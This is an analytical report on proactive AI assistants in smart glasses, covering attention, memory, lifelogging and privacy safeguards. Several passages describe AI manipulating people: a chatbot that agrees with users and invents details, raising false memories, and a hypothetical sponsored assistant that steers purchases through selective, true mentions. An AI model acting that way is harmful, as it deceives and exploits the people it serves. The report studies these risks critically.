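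Researchers could estimate how much prompts add to a behaviour each day by randomising them in the first few days, as in HeartSteps, and how quickly that effect declines by continuing to randomise for months. To find out whether novelty restores the effect, they could change the wording, voice or sponsor for a random half of the wearers partway through. Persistence is harder to measure. They would have to stop the prompts for randomly chosen people, some for a day and others for a month, and compare them with wearers who had never had any. Without that last group, they could miss a lasting change, because a micro-randomised trial compares prompted and unprompted moments in the same people, and a lasting change would affect both.

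They would also need each wearer's total spending, because a coffee bought today may replace one tomorrow. And they would need to keep counting people who stop wearing the glasses. If half the wearers dropped out, as in the four-week exercise study, an average over the rest would describe the people who minded the prompts least.

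## What prompts in the ear and eye do to attention

A suggestion from an assistant may make a wearer lose track of her conversation even if she ignores it. Researchers have studied this kind of interruption for years, mostly with phones. An assistant that speaks unasked also directs her attention by selecting which of the things around her to mention. This selection matters more for manipulation, because an assistant can use it to steer people without telling them anything false.

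### The cost of an alert nobody answers

*The Attentional Cost of Receiving a Cell Phone Notification* (Stothart, Mitchum and Yehnert, 2015) tested whether an alert distracts people who don't respond to it. Participants did a dull task that requires steady concentration. In the second half, the researchers called some people's own phones four times, sent four texts to others, and left a control group alone. Nobody checked their phone, but both groups that received alerts made more mistakes than the control group. According to Colby College's *A Tip on How to Improve Your Focus*, the increase in errors was similar to the loss of performance in studies of distracted drivers, though the tasks are very different.

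*New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* (Dolan, 2026) describes a newer experiment in which Hippolyte Fournier and co-authors gave 180 students a Stroop task, where people name the colour of a word that spells a different colour. A single notification on the screen slowed them for about seven seconds. The delay was longest among the 60 students whom the researchers had tricked into believing the messages were their own. The students normally received more than 100 notifications a day, which would add up to about 12 minutes of slower thinking if each one arrived during demanding work.

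Short interruptions can also make people lose their place. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Distractions in the OR* (2015), Altmann and colleagues found that interruptions of 2.8 seconds doubled the rate of errors in a task with a fixed sequence of steps, and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it. An assistant can say about eleven words in 4.4 seconds, though a wearer can ignore a remark, so it may be less disruptive than an interruption she has to deal with. In a children's intensive care unit, medication errors were more common when phone calls interrupted the nurses, according to a study summarised in PSNet's *Association between mobile telephone interruptions and medication administration errors* (2020). The study was observational, so hectic shifts may have caused both the calls and the errors.

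It is unclear whether people get used to a familiar sound. In *The hidden cost of a smartphone*, people responded more slowly when they heard phone notifications than when they heard control sounds. But in *Cell Phones Notifications Are Less Distracting Than a Buzzer* (Johnson, Mahoney and Halvorson, 2020), a common phone sound distracted people less than a buzzer did. A voice the wearer has heard for months could become easy to ignore, or it could catch her attention because the information is usually useful.

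### Switching alerts off

Laboratory tasks demand constant concentration, but most of daily life doesn't, so field experiments are a better guide to the overall harm to attention. In *Silence Your Phones*, Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn (2016) asked 221 students to spend one week with alerts on and their phones within reach, and another with alerts off and their phones out of sight. At the end of each week, the students rated how often they had experienced symptoms such as being easily distracted, from 1 (never) to 4 (often).

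Students' inattention averaged 2.38 in the week with alerts on and 2.27 in the week with them off. Kushlev and colleagues call this a medium effect (d = 0.44), but that figure matches a formula meant for comparing separate groups. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation, as in the nudging studies, gives about 0.19, which is small. Alerts had no significant direct effect on productivity or well-being. The students also knew when alerts were on, so they may have reported what they expected to feel.

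In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues used an app to control when 237 phone owners in India received notifications over two weeks. The app delivered them as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day (at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm), or not at all.

| Delivery | Inattention (1–5) | Felt interrupted (1–7) | Felt anxious (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
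| As usual | 2.52 | 2.86 | 2.68 |
| Hourly batches | 2.40 | 2.39 | 2.75 |
| Three batches a day | 2.08 | 2.32 | 2.89 |
| None | 2.59 | 2.07 | 3.17 |

Getting notifications in three batches a day made people clearly more attentive (d = −0.65 for inattention), while hourly batches did little. People who got no notifications felt least interrupted, but they were no more attentive than usual and were more anxious, apparently because they worried about missing something. The size of the benefit from batching is uncertain because Fitz and colleagues compared 28 outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and left out the 31 percent of participants who had completed too few surveys.

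Participants didn't seem to notice the benefit. Those who got three batches a day said they felt about as distracted as everyone else, and when asked several weeks later, participants reported no awareness of the effects. A wearer may be similarly bad at judging how her assistant affects her concentration.

*Beyond the Buzz* (2025) found even less benefit from silencing notifications. In this trial of 205 people, a week without notifications didn't change how often participants checked their phones or how long they used them, according to the phones' logs. It also had no effect on distraction, productivity or their sense of control. Their checking felt less like a habit, but they worried more about missing out.

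The laboratory and field results can both be right. An alert disrupts a demanding task for a few seconds, but people without alerts may interrupt themselves by checking, so a quiet phone frees up little attention over a week. A wearer who mutes her assistant might likewise take out her phone. Batching looks more promising for messages and news, but it would deliver many of a worn assistant's prompts too late to be useful. For example, a reminder not to buy soda has to reach her while she is at the snack counter.

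### Waiting for a suitable moment

People can leave a phone alert until later, but they must listen to a spoken prompt when it plays or miss it. Miksik, Munasinghe and colleagues (2020) argue in *Building Proactive Voice Assistants* that this makes a badly timed remark much more disturbing than a phone alert, and that a single such remark can make someone angry.

Miksik and colleagues built a home robot that uses cameras and microphones to detect who is in the room and what they are doing. It moves and lights up before it speaks, which gives the person time to get ready to listen. The researchers wanted such devices to stay silent unless confident that the person was willing to be interrupted. They also expected the number of spoken updates to grow as advertisers found ways to attract people's "ears".

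Good timing seems to help. Kushlev and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which notifications at random moments made people doing office tasks more frustrated and made the work take more effort, but notifications between tasks had neither effect. Gaps between tasks are harder to detect on a street, where someone who seems to be strolling may be rehearsing a difficult phone call.

A good time to interrupt the wearer may also be a good time for a sponsor to influence her. The tired woman in the café story was walking home with nothing much to do, so the paid suggestion was well timed by the standards of interruption research. Software that can detect when she is free to listen also has some information about when she might be easy to persuade.

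### AiGet's unrequested facts

*AiGet* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a proactive assistant on smart glasses in everyday places. The assistant was meant to help people learn about their surroundings, including things they would otherwise overlook. A camera films the scene and an eye tracker records where the wearer looks. The system can start searching for something to tell the wearer when the scene has changed and at least 12 seconds have passed, or when the wearer looks at one spot for at least a second.

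One AI model then works out what she is doing and whether her eyes are wandering, scanning related things or concentrating on one of them. A second model drafts several facts, using a profile of her interests and values, and gives each a score:

score = N × (P + U + S)

N is 1 if the fact is new to her, P if it matches her preferences, U if it is useful and S if it is surprising. Each is otherwise 0. The system discards any fact that scores below 2 and presents no more than two at a time. It reads them aloud while showing keywords, emojis and a picture at the edge of her view. With a small mouse worn as a ring, she can cancel a fact, mute the voice, ask a question or switch the system off.

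Eighteen people from a university in Singapore used AiGet in 40 sessions of walking, shopping, eating out or visiting exhibitions. The average session lasted 43 minutes and included 54 unrequested facts, about one every 48 seconds, but only 2.3 questions from the wearer. Wearers cancelled about 4 percent of the unrequested facts and rated the distraction at 2.2 out of 7. Ratings stayed good among the six people who used AiGet repeatedly over about a week.

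Most participants seem to have enjoyed AiGet. One was amazed to learn that two concrete walls they often passed on campus were pieces of the Berlin Wall. Sixteen of the 18 said that AiGet made them more observant and curious. One later spotted a hornbill building a nest when he wasn't wearing the glasses. Another participant felt that facts which were merely nice to know weren't worth the effort of listening.

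These results show that people will tolerate a surprising number of prompts, but they don't show that the prompts left attention unaffected. Cai and colleagues had no comparison group and relied on ratings, which can miss changes in attention, as the batching experiment suggests. They also chose undemanding activities, and an experimenter filmed the participants. One of AiGet's published facts, about a Japanese gin, is 27 words long and would take about 11 seconds to say. If that length is typical and the sound is on, the voice would talk for nearly a quarter of the session.

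Right after a session, wearers could recall only about seven new things from the 54 unrequested facts they had heard. A remark could still influence what a wearer buys, because its effect only has to last until the wearer pays.

### Steering by what goes unmentioned

AiGet affected some choices. One participant picked a drink he had never tried, and another ordered an unfamiliar dish after the system described its taste and preparation. A third compared the calories in several kinds of beans, including some she hadn't noticed on the shelf. These are anecdotes about satisfied users, but they show that unrequested facts can reach people while they are deciding what to buy.

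The system is designed to compare products when the wearer concentrates on one of them, which is often when she is deciding. In a test on recorded footage, a participant looked at a shelf of Japanese alcohol. The software inferred that they were probably choosing a bottle and described two gins, Roku and Hendrick's, but none of the others.

No assistant could describe every bottle, so whether leaving things out is manipulative depends on the rule for choosing what to mention. Suppose a company added a fourth term to the sum in AiGet's formula, worth 1 if a product's maker had paid. A new fact about an ordinary product would still need to meet two of the three conditions in the brackets, but one about a sponsored product would need to meet only one. Of the eight possible combinations of those conditions, the rule would let through four for ordinary products and seven for sponsored ones, and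 every fact could still be accurate.

An assistant can also choose which facts to mention about a single product. Cai and colleagues give the example of full-fat milk, which has useful vitamins and minerals but also a lot of fat. They suggest that an assistant should choose according to the wearer's needs, perhaps stressing nutrients when she is ill and calories when she is trying to lose weight, or should alternate between the good and bad points over time. A dairy company would presumably want it to mention the vitamins every time. An assistant can be selective about people too. At a party, it might mention that the man by the window likes sailing and say nothing about the woman next to him, and the wearer would be more likely to start talking to the man.

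A small calculation with invented figures shows how a true statement can mislead. Suppose half the cafés in a town are good. At a good café, four out of five facts that the assistant could mention are favourable, and at a bad one, only one in five is. If the assistant picks a fact at random and it turns out to be favourable, the chance that the café is good is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

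A sponsored assistant that always picks a favourable fact can find one for any café, good or bad. The wearer therefore learns nothing about the café's quality from hearing it, and the chance that the café is good stays at 50 percent. If she thinks the assistant is neutral, she will be far too confident that the café is good. She can't tell the difference from the sentence she hears, because a neutral assistant could say the same thing. Checking the fact won't reveal how it was chosen, because the fact is true.

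Experience might eventually make her suspicious. After ten visits, she would have found about five good cafés when she expected eight. But she wouldn't learn about the better cafés that the assistant never mentioned. She would notice that one was missing only if she already knew about it or happened to look up at the right time.

People often miss things in plain view while they attend to something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Cai and colleagues found that this was one reason people wanted such an assistant. So the people who gain most from having things pointed out are also badly placed to notice when the assistant leaves something out. The company can spot omissions more easily because its software has already drafted and scored the facts it discards.

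The sceptics would point out that a sighted wearer can still see the other cafés on the street, and AiGet seems to have encouraged people to look around. Being able to see alternatives protects her less when she is in a hurry.

### Quieter prompts

Designers have good reasons to make assistants less noticeable. For *SpeechLess*, Kim, Jadeja and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to wear Ray-Ban Meta glasses for a week. Participants avoided speaking to the assistant in places such as libraries and offices, and some felt that people were staring at them. The researchers' system remembers what a wearer has asked before, along with the place, time and activity. A wearer at her usual bus stop can say "bus?" or just press a button, and the system infers that she wants the timetable. It asks her to confirm when it is unsure.

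An unobtrusive prompt may disturb the wearer less but also give her less reason to question it. Someone who asks for the bus times knows what she wanted and can judge whether she got it. If a line of text appears unasked at the edge of her view, she may absorb it without wondering why the system chose it. Cai and colleagues propose adding references when a claim is especially surprising, since constant references would overwhelm people. But a sponsor may be able to influence her with unsurprising claims, such as "That café is quiet," which would probably appear without a source.

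AiGet wearers thought that 1.6 facts per session were wrong in museums and art exhibitions, but only 0.1 on casual walks. People may be more likely to question what they hear when they have something to check it against, such as museum labels. AiGet may also have made more mistakes about exhibits.

More noticeable prompts won't necessarily get more scrutiny. Someone interrupted by a loud voice while crossing a road has little attention left for judging what it says, but might give some thought to a quiet remark heard while sitting on a park bench. None of these studies tested how a prompt's noticeability affects scrutiny. The notification experiments measured distraction but not whether people believed the messages, and Cai and colleagues didn't compare more and less noticeable versions of the same prompt.

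A supermarket would be a good place to test this. Researchers could give wearers a shopping list and ask them to count something as they walked, such as the staff they passed. Lapses in attention would show up as counting errors. Half the wearers would hear the assistant's remarks in a clear voice after a chime, and the rest would hear the same words spoken softly without a chime. Some remarks would contain a mistake that the wearer could catch by reading a label, such as naming the wrong yoghurt as the one with the least sugar. An eye tracker would record whether the wearer looked at the label.

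If the soft voice caused fewer counting errors but people also caught fewer of its mistakes, there would be a real trade-off. Detecting a drop from 40 to 30 percent in the share of mistakes caught would take about 360 false remarks per version, by the earlier rule of thumb for comparing two success rates. Thirty wearers could hear 12 each, but the researchers would need somewhat more people because each person's reactions are related to one another.

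The same trial could measure the effect of selecting which products to mention. Whenever two products deserved a mention, the software would mention only one, chosen at random. The researchers could then compare how often wearers bought the mentioned and omitted products. At the end, they would ask wearers which products the assistant had left out. If the mentions changed what wearers bought but wearers could only guess at the omissions, a sponsor could steer them in the same way without lying.

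## How an assistant that records daily life can affect memory

An assistant that selects what to mention affects what its wearer notices at the time. If it also keeps a lifelog, a continuous record of her day from worn cameras, microphones or other sensors, it can affect what she remembers afterwards. This matters for the sceptics' case, because a wearer who is told that she loved a certain café last month can check the claim against little except her own memory. Researchers have mostly tested lifelogs as memory aids, and the false-memory experiments with AI used pictures, videos and articles about strangers, so the evidence on how an assistant affects a wearer's memory of her own past is indirect.

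### Remembering an event and working out that it happened

Microsoft researchers in Cambridge designed SenseCam, a camera worn around the neck. It took a picture through a fish-eye lens when its sensors detected a change in light or infrared radiation, and otherwise every 90 seconds. For *Do Life-Logging Technologies Support Memory for the Past?* (2007), Sellen, Fogg and colleagues had 19 students wear it for two days. It took an average of 643 pictures per eight-hour day, and the students took others by pressing a button. The researchers compared the students' memories of those days with their memories of the days just before and after, when they hadn't worn the camera.

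The students first had two minutes to write down what they could recall from half a day. Next, they put ten pictures in order, either their own or, for a day without the camera, another student's. They then had two more minutes to add to their account. They marked an event "remember" if they could relive it, and "know" if they had only worked out that it must have happened, for example because they had a music lesson every Tuesday. The researchers ran the test after about 3 and 10 days, and ten of the students came back after four months.

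Students remembered more events when they saw their own pictures than when they saw another student's. This advantage didn't detectably change over time, though Sellen and colleagues suspect that pictures become less able to revive a memory as it fades. For events that students knew about but didn't remember, their own pictures helped them infer as much after four months as after three days, while the other student's pictures became less helpful over time.

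As time passes, a wearer may increasingly use her lifelog to infer what she did instead of reliving it. Inference is fine for finding lost keys, but it lets whoever picks the pictures influence what she concludes. The students recognised their own pictures more than 80 percent of the time and seldom claimed someone else's, so a wearer would often reject a picture planted from a stranger's day. The test did not measure whether students would notice a missing picture. The researchers also could not check whether the events students reported had really happened.

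Students recalled more about the days they wore the camera than about other days, even before they had seen any pictures. After four months, they remembered almost nothing about the other days. Wearing the camera had made the camera days unusual. Some students said that people had commented on the device, and some recalled funny moments when they had taken pictures. Sellen and colleagues call this a flaw in their design, because the camera's novelty may explain part of its benefit. Glasses worn every day would presumably lose that novelty.

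### What an evening review leaves out

A recording of daily life is too long to rewatch, so software has to choose which parts to show the user. That choice can strengthen some memories and weaken others, because recalling some things makes related things harder to recall. Psychologists call this effect retrieval-induced forgetting.

Cinel, Cortis Mack and Ward (2018), in *Towards Augmented Human Memory*, tested whether recalling some of a day's experiences in an end-of-day review could make related ones harder to remember. They took people on a campus tour and showed them objects in different places, with a comment about each. Participants later saw photographs of half the objects from half the places, and tried to name each object and recall the comment. After a delay, they heard the name of each place and listed every object they could remember from it.

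People recalled more of the objects they had reviewed, but fewer of the other objects from those same places than of objects from places they hadn't reviewed at all. The result held in a scavenger hunt in which people picked the objects themselves. In later experiments, the researchers designed review schedules to raise or lower recall of particular items. *Be careful what you recall*, by Somos, Mazzoni and colleagues, also examines the effect in people's memories of their own lives.

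Suppose a wearer has tried four cafés near her office, and every evening the assistant shows her a picture of the same one and asks what she ordered. She will probably remember that café better. If the effect carries over, she will also find it harder to think of the other three when a friend asks for a suggestion, even though the assistant has said nothing false and hasn't mentioned them.

The effect may not carry over fully. The participants had to retrieve names and comments, so a slideshow that the wearer only watches might have a weaker effect. A café she visits every week is also surely harder to forget than an object she saw once. The same technique could also serve her own goals, such as practising the names of new colleagues, which is closer to what Cinel and colleagues intended.

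### Assistants that bring back the past

Newer systems use language models to answer questions about what the wearer has seen and heard. *REMORA* (2026), which presents a voice-based memory assistant, reviews several of them. Memoro gives short answers through an audio wearable, and in one mode it infers what the wearer is trying to recall before she asks. Memoro made people more confident in their recall without making their conversations worse. MemPal helps older adults find things at home. ProMemAssist runs on smart glasses, models what the wearer is holding in mind, and weighs the benefit of a reminder against how much it would interrupt her.

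*AR Secretary Agent* (2025) describes glasses that record and summarise conversations. When the wearer meets someone again, the glasses show the person's name and a summary of their last encounter. People retrieved information much better with this help than from memory alone, as expected when the answer is displayed. But the wearer then relies on the summary. If it records that a man "seemed impatient", she may greet him coolly, even if he was only worried about missing his train.

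In *Memento*, Kim, Yang and Kaufman (2026) built an assistant that stores each question the wearer asks, along with the answer, the object she asked about, the place, the time and what she was doing. When those circumstances recur, the assistant fetches an up-to-date answer and displays it beside the object. Someone who once asked about the weather while leaving for work could see a forecast by the front door the next morning.

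Nine people used a version of the system on a Meta Quest 3 headset in 25 sessions over two to four days. They created 196 entries, and the system brought up 135 of them again without being asked. One participant said it gave him the answers before he checked. For another, the system mistook a square grocery bag for luggage and offered him a travel time. Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether the system affected what people remembered or how well.

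Memento shows the wearer the place, time and activity that triggered an entry, and she can delete the entry or change how often the system brings things back. She would learn less from a voice that simply mentioned running shoes. However, a list of her questions and the circumstances that prompted them also shows when and where she tends to want things, which would be useful to an advertiser.

### Predicting what the wearer will say

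A record of conversations can reveal more than interests. In *Before You Say It*, Samaradivakara, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 people smartwatches that recorded speech for 7 to 10 days, producing more than 1,000 hours of audio. Participants had to get the consent of people around them before recording each conversation, which may have made some of the talk more guarded than usual.

The researchers didn't try to predict anyone's exact words. They predicted the purpose of the next reply, such as whether the person would disclose something, deflect a question or give advice. Their software searches past conversations for rules of this form:

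IF a situation arises, THEN the person tends to respond in a certain way, BUT NOT under some exception.

For example, someone might deflect when an authority figure challenges him but not when a friend does. The software estimates the strength of each rule from E, the number of supporting cases, and C, the number of contrary ones:

strength ∝ E / (E + C)

It then selects the rules that fit the current conversation and passes them to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which makes the prediction. A second model scored each prediction from 0 to 1 by how well it matched a description of the actual reply.

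| Information given to the model | All replies | Habits people wanted to change |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation only | 0.463 | 0.607 |
| Full history of conversations | 0.502 | 0.619 |
| Rules from the person's history | 0.597 | 0.858 |
| Rules from another participant's history | 0.460 | Not reported |

These scores can be compared with each other, but they aren't percentages of correct predictions. Predictions based on another participant's rules scored no better than predictions made with no history, so the benefit came from knowing the particular person. Forty human raters also preferred the predictions based on the person's own rules, ranking them first of four methods in 43 percent of comparisons.

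Participants had reviewed the rules and flagged 114 that described behaviour they wanted to change. The last column covers 912 moments when the software judged that one of those rules applied. All the methods scored higher on these moments, so the replies were evidently easier to predict, but this was also where the person's own rules gave their largest advantage.

One participant tended to hold back ideas and agree with a supervisor. When someone asked whether they had missed anything, the model without any history predicted that the participant would make a suggestion, while the model with the rules correctly predicted that the participant would go along with the plan. A coach could use such a rule to help someone speak up, but a seller could use it to get someone to agree by having the assistant sound like a boss asking for approval.

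An assistant that records conversations can also learn when its wearer can be swayed from other people's attempts, such as a salesperson who talked her into buying a warranty or a friend who always gets her to stay for another drink. The earlier estimate that finding one wearer's weak points would take weeks or years assumed that the assistant had to test its own prompts. Rosenberg's picture of an assistant that learns individual weaknesses is therefore more plausible than that estimate alone suggested.

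But the experiment tested prediction, not persuasion. Someone who gives in to her boss, who can punish a refusal, may not give in to an assistant in her glasses. In the trials of personal data in written chats, knowing more about someone didn't make arguments much more convincing, and the same may be true here. The rules also made predictions worse for one participant.

Seven participants discussed their patterns again a few months later. Several said that seeing the patterns had made them more self-aware and sometimes helped them begin to change. One valued reminders on the watch because they were "something I can't really avoid", a quality that would also make such reminders useful to advertisers.

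Wearers might also sell their records. Wang and Chen (2025), in *MIRIX*, present a memory system that they think would suit AI glasses, and propose a marketplace where people could share or sell their memories. They plan encryption and detailed permissions so users could choose what to trade. But a wearer who sells a month of harmless conversations may not realise that a buyer could use them to work out when she tends to give in.

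### Misleading questions

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that a conversation with AI can alter memory. In the study, 200 people watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery and were assigned to one of four groups. One group went straight to the memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of the five was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

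One of these groups answered in an online form, another answered a scripted chatbot, and the last talked to a chatbot that ran on a language model. The researchers had prompted the language model to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. If someone answered yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot confirmed the answer, added that the footage might show the robbers' vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail. The table shows how many of the five false details people accepted on average.

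| Condition | Immediately | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The difference between the first and last groups was large at the start (d ≈ 1.2, calculated from the published averages). It shrank from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points over the week because people who had heard no misleading questions made more mistakes of their own. People in the last group were still more confident in their false memories than people in the first.

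The scripted chatbot wasn't significantly worse than the form, so putting the questions in a chat window made little difference. The harm seems to have come from the agreement and the invented details. That is worrying because assistants readily agree with their users. If a wearer's assistant asks whether she wants to go back to the café with the lovely lemon cake, it assumes she liked the cake. If she says yes, the assistant may add an invented detail, such as that she called the cake the best in town.

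She might well resist this because she ate the cake herself, whereas Chan and colleagues tested people's memory of a robbery involving a stranger, which they had seen once. The researchers also told the chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot, which may have given the chatbot extra authority.

A chatbot can also improve memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) had a chatbot ask mock witnesses a short series of systematic questions soon after the event, which improved their memory in later interviews. An assistant that asks "What did you think of the café?" could therefore help its wearer remember the visit, while a leading question might distort that memory.

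A follow-up, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), compared conversations with summaries, which memory assistants produce all the time. In the study, 180 people read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting. They were divided into five groups of 36. Two groups then read a summary of the article, two discussed it with a chatbot, and one did neither. The summary and the chatbot were each accurate for one group and included false points for the other. Those who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories of the article and the fewest correct ones.

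The paper's abstract states that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that this increase was small enough to be due to chance. The experiment tested only immediate recall of something people had no personal stake in. It suggests that discussing the day with an assistant is riskier than reading its notes, at least when the assistant is wrong.

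### Edited pictures

Glasses also take photographs, which AI can alter. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 pictures for two minutes, had them play Pac-Man for two more, and then showed them a second set. In the second set, some people saw pictures of which AI had altered half, for example by changing a bride's expression or adding a military vehicle. Others saw five-second videos that AI had made from the pictures, with or without such edits. Everyone then answered questions about the original pictures.

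People who saw the same pictures twice had false memories about 18.9 percent of the 12 details that the researchers had altered for other groups. The rate was 31.4 percent for people who saw edited pictures and 38.7 percent for those who saw videos made from edited pictures. It was 23.7 percent for videos made from unedited pictures, which wasn't a clear increase. People who saw videos made from edited pictures were also more confident in their false memories, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.5.

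People formed false memories even though the researchers labelled the pictures "AI-enhanced" in every condition. Without an unlabelled condition, the experiment can't show how many more mistakes people would have made without the label. People saw each original for about five seconds on average and couldn't go back to it, so some may have mixed up two similar pictures they had just seen. That is a weaker effect than losing a settled memory of one's own wedding.

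Changing a detail in a memory is also different from inventing an event. Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell persuaded about a quarter of participants in an experiment that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children, and a larger replication in 2023 reported 35 percent. According to Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*, a reanalysis of the replication found that nobody had formed a fully false memory. Many participants had described real events or expressed serious doubt about the invented parts. Scientific American's *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* presents the reanalysis team's own argument.

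An assistant would probably struggle to convince its wearer that she had visited a café she had never entered, but making a real visit seem more pleasant than it was looks easier. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails*, describes a study in which highly plausible events were much more likely to produce false beliefs, but only when people heard that the event had happened just once. A single enjoyable coffee is a highly plausible event of this kind.

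People can also forget where an idea came from. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 participants came up with ideas and developed them, with or without AI. When asked later whether they had used AI, they sometimes misremembered. A wearer who heard about a café from a sponsored assistant may later believe that she thought of it herself. Mercier's defence would then fail even if she distrusts sponsors, because she can't discount a source she has forgotten.

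### When a recording can correct the mistake

Defenders of lifelogging can reply that false memories are a problem for people without recordings. A witness who could replay the robbery would see that nobody arrived by car. A wearer who doubts that she praised the lemon cake could listen to what she said. This is a strong argument for disputes about specific words or actions, and probably the best reason to keep a lifelog. It holds if the system keeps the original recording, the wearer can inspect it, and each summary links to the moment it describes.

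Current research systems often fail the first condition. The smartwatch study deleted the audio as soon as software had transcribed it, and Memento stored no raw images. Both choices protect privacy but remove the evidence. Participants in the smartwatch study flagged about 2.5 percent of segments as having the wrong speaker or context, but they had to rely on the transcript and their own memory because the audio was gone.

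Assistants may also keep summaries instead of original recordings to save storage. MIRIX takes a screenshot every 1.5 seconds and, about once a minute, extracts what seems relevant. In a test on three students' computers, it needed 99.9 percent less storage than a system that searched the screenshots, largely because it keeps text instead of pictures, and it answered questions 35 percent more accurately. When its store of basic facts about the user is nearly full, the software rewrites it to make room. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that such rewriting can introduce errors, which nobody can trace without the original.

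Keeping the original audio and pictures takes less storage than one might expect. The figures in this table are based on 16 waking hours a day, speech compressed to 24 kilobits a second and 100 kilobytes per picture.

| Record | One day | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures at SenseCam's average rate | 129 MB | 47 GB |
| Continuous sound | 173 MB | 63 GB |
| One picture a second | 5.8 GB | 2.1 TB |

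A year of sound and occasional pictures would take up about 110 GB, which many phones can hold. Privacy is therefore a harder objection to keeping originals than storage space, especially for other people in the recording, and limits on storing data would make some corrections impossible. An "original" also has to be saved before any automatic editing. Some phone cameras already combine the best parts of several shots, so even the first picture the wearer sees may show a scene that didn't happen exactly that way.

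Even if she can access the recordings, she may not check them. People rarely check a memory they feel sure of, and both the agreeable chatbot and the edited videos made people surer of their mistakes. *Pixel Memories* (Elagroudy, Rzayev and colleagues, 2025), a study of lifelog summaries, also found that people overestimate how accurate their memories are. A summary that plays the relevant ten seconds when she taps it would probably correct more errors than an archive she has to search.

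Researchers could test this by having the assistant summarise each wearer's day every evening and change one harmless detail, such as who suggested lunch. Some wearers would get only the summary, some would also get a searchable archive, and some would get a summary with each sentence linked to the recording. A week later, the researchers would test whether the links had prevented false memories and check how many wearers had opened them. They would then have to correct every altered detail and check that the correction had worked.

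Even a perfect recording may not match the day as the wearer experienced it. *Thanks for the memory* (Harper, 2007) found that SenseCam's pictures gave people a different view of daily life from the one they remembered, and that they enjoyed this. A camera can record someone's lunch, but not that she was too worried to taste it. An assistant can also cause retrieval-induced forgetting even if it reviews only true events. To avoid that, the wearer would have to choose what the evening review covers, or the software would have to pick events at random.

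## Which safeguards work

A wearer who keeps the original recordings of her day can use them to correct a false memory, but a company could use the same recordings to learn when she gives in to persuasion. Safeguards for wearable assistants often conflict like this, so it helps to know which step of the feedback loop each one interrupts. A rule can govern what the glasses sense, what the company stores, whether it infers emotion, who chooses the objective, when the assistant speaks, or what the system learns from the wearer's reactions. Researchers have tested hardly any of these rules on people wearing a sponsored assistant, so the case for most of them rests on chatbot experiments and reasoning about the loop.

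### Limits on sensing

Glasses can't influence anyone with information they can't see or hear, and most of the promises companies made in 2026 concern what the glasses can see and hear. Google's new smart glasses go on sale on 10 December 2026, and the company described their protections a month earlier in Izadi's *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (2026). According to Pogorelec's *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (2026), a light comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video for her gallery, and sensors are designed to block the camera if someone covers the light. Directional microphones focus on the wearer's voice. When she asks Gemini about a scene, the glasses are designed to redact bystanders' faces before the model processes the image. KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem* adds that this redaction doesn't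 apply to the photos and videos she saves.

Meta's glasses have a similar light with no off switch. In July, Meta (2026) said that the camera stops working if the glasses detect that someone has covered, altered or destroyed the light, and that it takes legal action against people who sell tampering services. *Meta says AI glasses fix stops users from secretly recording others* (CBS News) reports that wearers could previously start filming and then cover the light, but that Meta had fixed this by September. Meta also told CBS News that some tampering services had shut down as a result.

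| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Covered recording light | Designed to block the camera | Disables the camera, even during a recording |
| Images the assistant analyses | Not used to train AI | May be used to train AI unless the wearer opts out |
| Facial recognition | No plans to add it | Explored, but not in active development in June 2026 |

These lights protect bystanders. Both companies describe the light as a signal that the wearer is capturing something for her gallery. That signal doesn't show when the assistant is looking at a shelf to recommend something from it. The lights also don't protect every bystander, since a blind person can't see them and a worker may not dare ask her boss to stop filming.

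The wearer can check a physical barrier more easily than a promise about what the software does. Android Central's *Why Meta's new smart AI glasses might not be for everyone* notes that Solos, a rival maker, offers a cover for the camera. Meta's audio-only glasses have no camera, a change that *Meta Releases New 'Audio-Only' Glasses To Combat Privacy Concerns* (Kashif, 2026) links to worries about filming. But neither design would prevent an assistant from suggesting a café that paid to be recommended, because that takes only a location and a voice.

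In Android Developers' *AI in your app*, Google also advises outside developers not to assume they can record just because an app is open, and to wait for an explicit trigger such as a gesture. This works well for an assistant that answers requests, but an always-available one has no obvious trigger to wait for, and a wearer who taps "allow" once in the morning has agreed to a whole day of sensing.

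### Limits on storing, and processing on the device

Storage limits should make it harder for a company to learn a wearer's habits. According to Pogorelec, Google promises to keep the camera images that Gemini analyses out of the wearer's Gemini history, AI training and ad targeting. Of the late-2026 promises, this is the most directly relevant to manipulation. It covers images, but neither Pogorelec nor KSL reports an equivalent promise about what the wearer says or what Gemini replies. If a wearer asks whether a café's cakes look good, Google may discard the picture but keep a record of her interest in cake.

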